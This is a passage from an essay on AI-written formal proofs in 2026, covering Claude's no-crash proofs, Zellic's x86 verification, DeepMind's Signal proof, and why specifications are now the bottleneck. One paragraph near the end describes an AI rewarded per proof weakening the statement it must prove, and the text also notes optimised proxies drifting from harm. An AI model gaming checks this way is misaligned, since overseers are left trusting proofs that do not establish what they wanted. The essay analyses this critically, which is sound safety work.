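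The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it holds for 239 entry points. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Rocq checks every step of the proofs, so people only have to read the property and the description of the machine.

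Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the bugs let certain inputs overflow a block of memory in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The guarantees cover only the listed entry points, and they apply to a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, an architecture with fairly simple instructions. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips with a different standard library, as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). The proof doesn't cover those systems because the compiled program is different.

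Leip's company, Zellic, is trying to close that gap for x86, which takes a lot of work. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simpler library on RISC-V, and 316 in the version that the common library selected for Zellic's processor. Zellic's first published proof covers a complete run of one program, but it assumes a particular processor, no outside interference and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the main part of the program begins.

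In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. They give the proof's length as over three million lines in the proof assistant Lean, while press accounts give more than six million. Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) says that human experts decided what to prove, the agents took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of Signal's library. DeepMind has published the files, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code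 meets its security* (2026), so outsiders can read the definitions and rerun the checks.

### Why a crash is easier to specify than harm

A crash means the same thing in every program and happens inside the machine, so a specification that rules out crashes doesn't have to mention what the program is for. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy that specification, just as the controller that gives almost no vancomycin satisfies the overdose limit.

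Proving that a program also gives the right answer requires a separate definition of "right". RFC 1950, a public standard, provides one for zlib, a widely used compression method, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation conforms to it. Most programs have no such document. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, faults in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website doesn't crash when it accepts the same voucher twice, so a tool can recognise the fault only if somebody has specified that each voucher works once.

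The further a property reaches beyond the machine, the more the specification has to describe:

| Property | What the proof has to model | Where the definition comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The program never crashes | The processor and operating system | The same for all programs |
| The output follows the format | The same | A published standard |
| Nobody else can read the message | Also what an attacker can do | Cryptographers |
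| Each voucher works once | Also the shop's records and rules | The shop |
| The advice harms nobody | Also readers, their bodies and whoever they affect | People disagree |

Proving that a program does no harm is difficult even when it can only affect other programs. Programmers can prove that their own software withstands attack because they have its code. To prove that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's database, they would need the code of every database it might reach.

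Developers could choose a measurable proxy for harm, such as user complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for it. They also consider requiring only that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. That would avoid modelling the person reading the advice, but nobody can yet reliably extract a black-box model's beliefs.

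The advances of late 2026 therefore help the verifier much more than the other parts of the Guaranteed Safe AI programme. They greatly reduce the work of verification, but they do not supply a world model of biology or society. They also bring some of the programme's more modest goals within reach, such as a login system that provably refuses wrong credentials, which would protect hospitals and power stations from AI-driven attacks.

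### The specification as the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs have become easier to produce, the difficulty has moved to specification and modelling. They have an interest in this conclusion because their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in this work, but much of their evidence comes from other people's studies.

They give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that memory stays intact, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part waits forever. Someone also has to decide whether to assume the computer can run out of memory.

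Tolmach and Klaus also worry that an AI may prove things about its own description of a program instead of the program itself. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic had a model restate a piece of software in Lean, which produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them. But if the description leaves out an error path, a proof about the description doesn't apply to the program. Working from compiled code, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, avoids this problem because the proof is about the instructions that run.

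Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts that advantage but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Anyone can confirm a bug report by trying it, but a proof makes a claim about all inputs, so a single mistake in a definition can invalidate it. Earlier landmark systems such as seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, went through peer review and years of use, and people still found bugs in them. AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software, perhaps a thousandfold by Keles's guess, and few of the new specifications will get that scrutiny. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified" and instead name which properties of which system they have verified, which seems right and has no drawback.

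### Whether AI can write and check specifications

The results that Tolmach and Klaus collect are discouraging so far. In the SysMoBench benchmark, Claude had to describe how the database Etcd keeps several servers in agreement. Etcd uses a method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. For another system, ZooKeeper, the AI-written specification kept every vote that a server had cast, whereas the real program replaces an old vote with the new one. Leading AI models scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

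AI systems make similar errors when they translate mathematical statements into formal language. One test used a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5, or 45). An AI translator wrote it in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Language models are also unreliable reviewers. When they judged AI-written specifications for Rust programs, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

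An AI system rewarded for each completed proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove, because that is often easier than fixing the program. Its assurance that a specification is adequate is therefore weak evidence, and better evidence has to come from another source.

Some of that evidence is easy to gather. A solver that receives an empty input range will "prove" any property, so the tool should first have to find one input that satisfies the assumptions. It would find none if the assumption were 3ˣ = 5 for a whole number x. To check that a model matches the code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. That could have exposed ZooKeeper's extra votes if some test had a server change its vote.

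Deliberately adding bugs to a program tests whether its specification is strong enough to expose them. DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a specification that misses half of all such bugs would still catch both a quarter of the time. Catching 59 out of 59 randomly chosen past bugs would show, with 95% confidence, that the specification catches at least 95% of bugs of that kind. The tests should also include programs that do nothing, because a specification made only of prohibitions would accept them.

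None of these checks establishes what people wanted. If one model writes the code, the specification and the review, it may repeat a misreading in all three. As with the fever rules, a second specification helps only if somebody writes it independently of the first. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could then search for cases in which the two disagree. This is promising because experts can judge a concrete case much more easily than a page of logic, but the search cannot reveal an omission that both specifications share.

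If two versions of the fever rules differed on an infant whose only abnormal result was a urine test, a paediatrician could quickly say which version follows the guideline. We would need records of what happened to such infants to find out which version is better for them.
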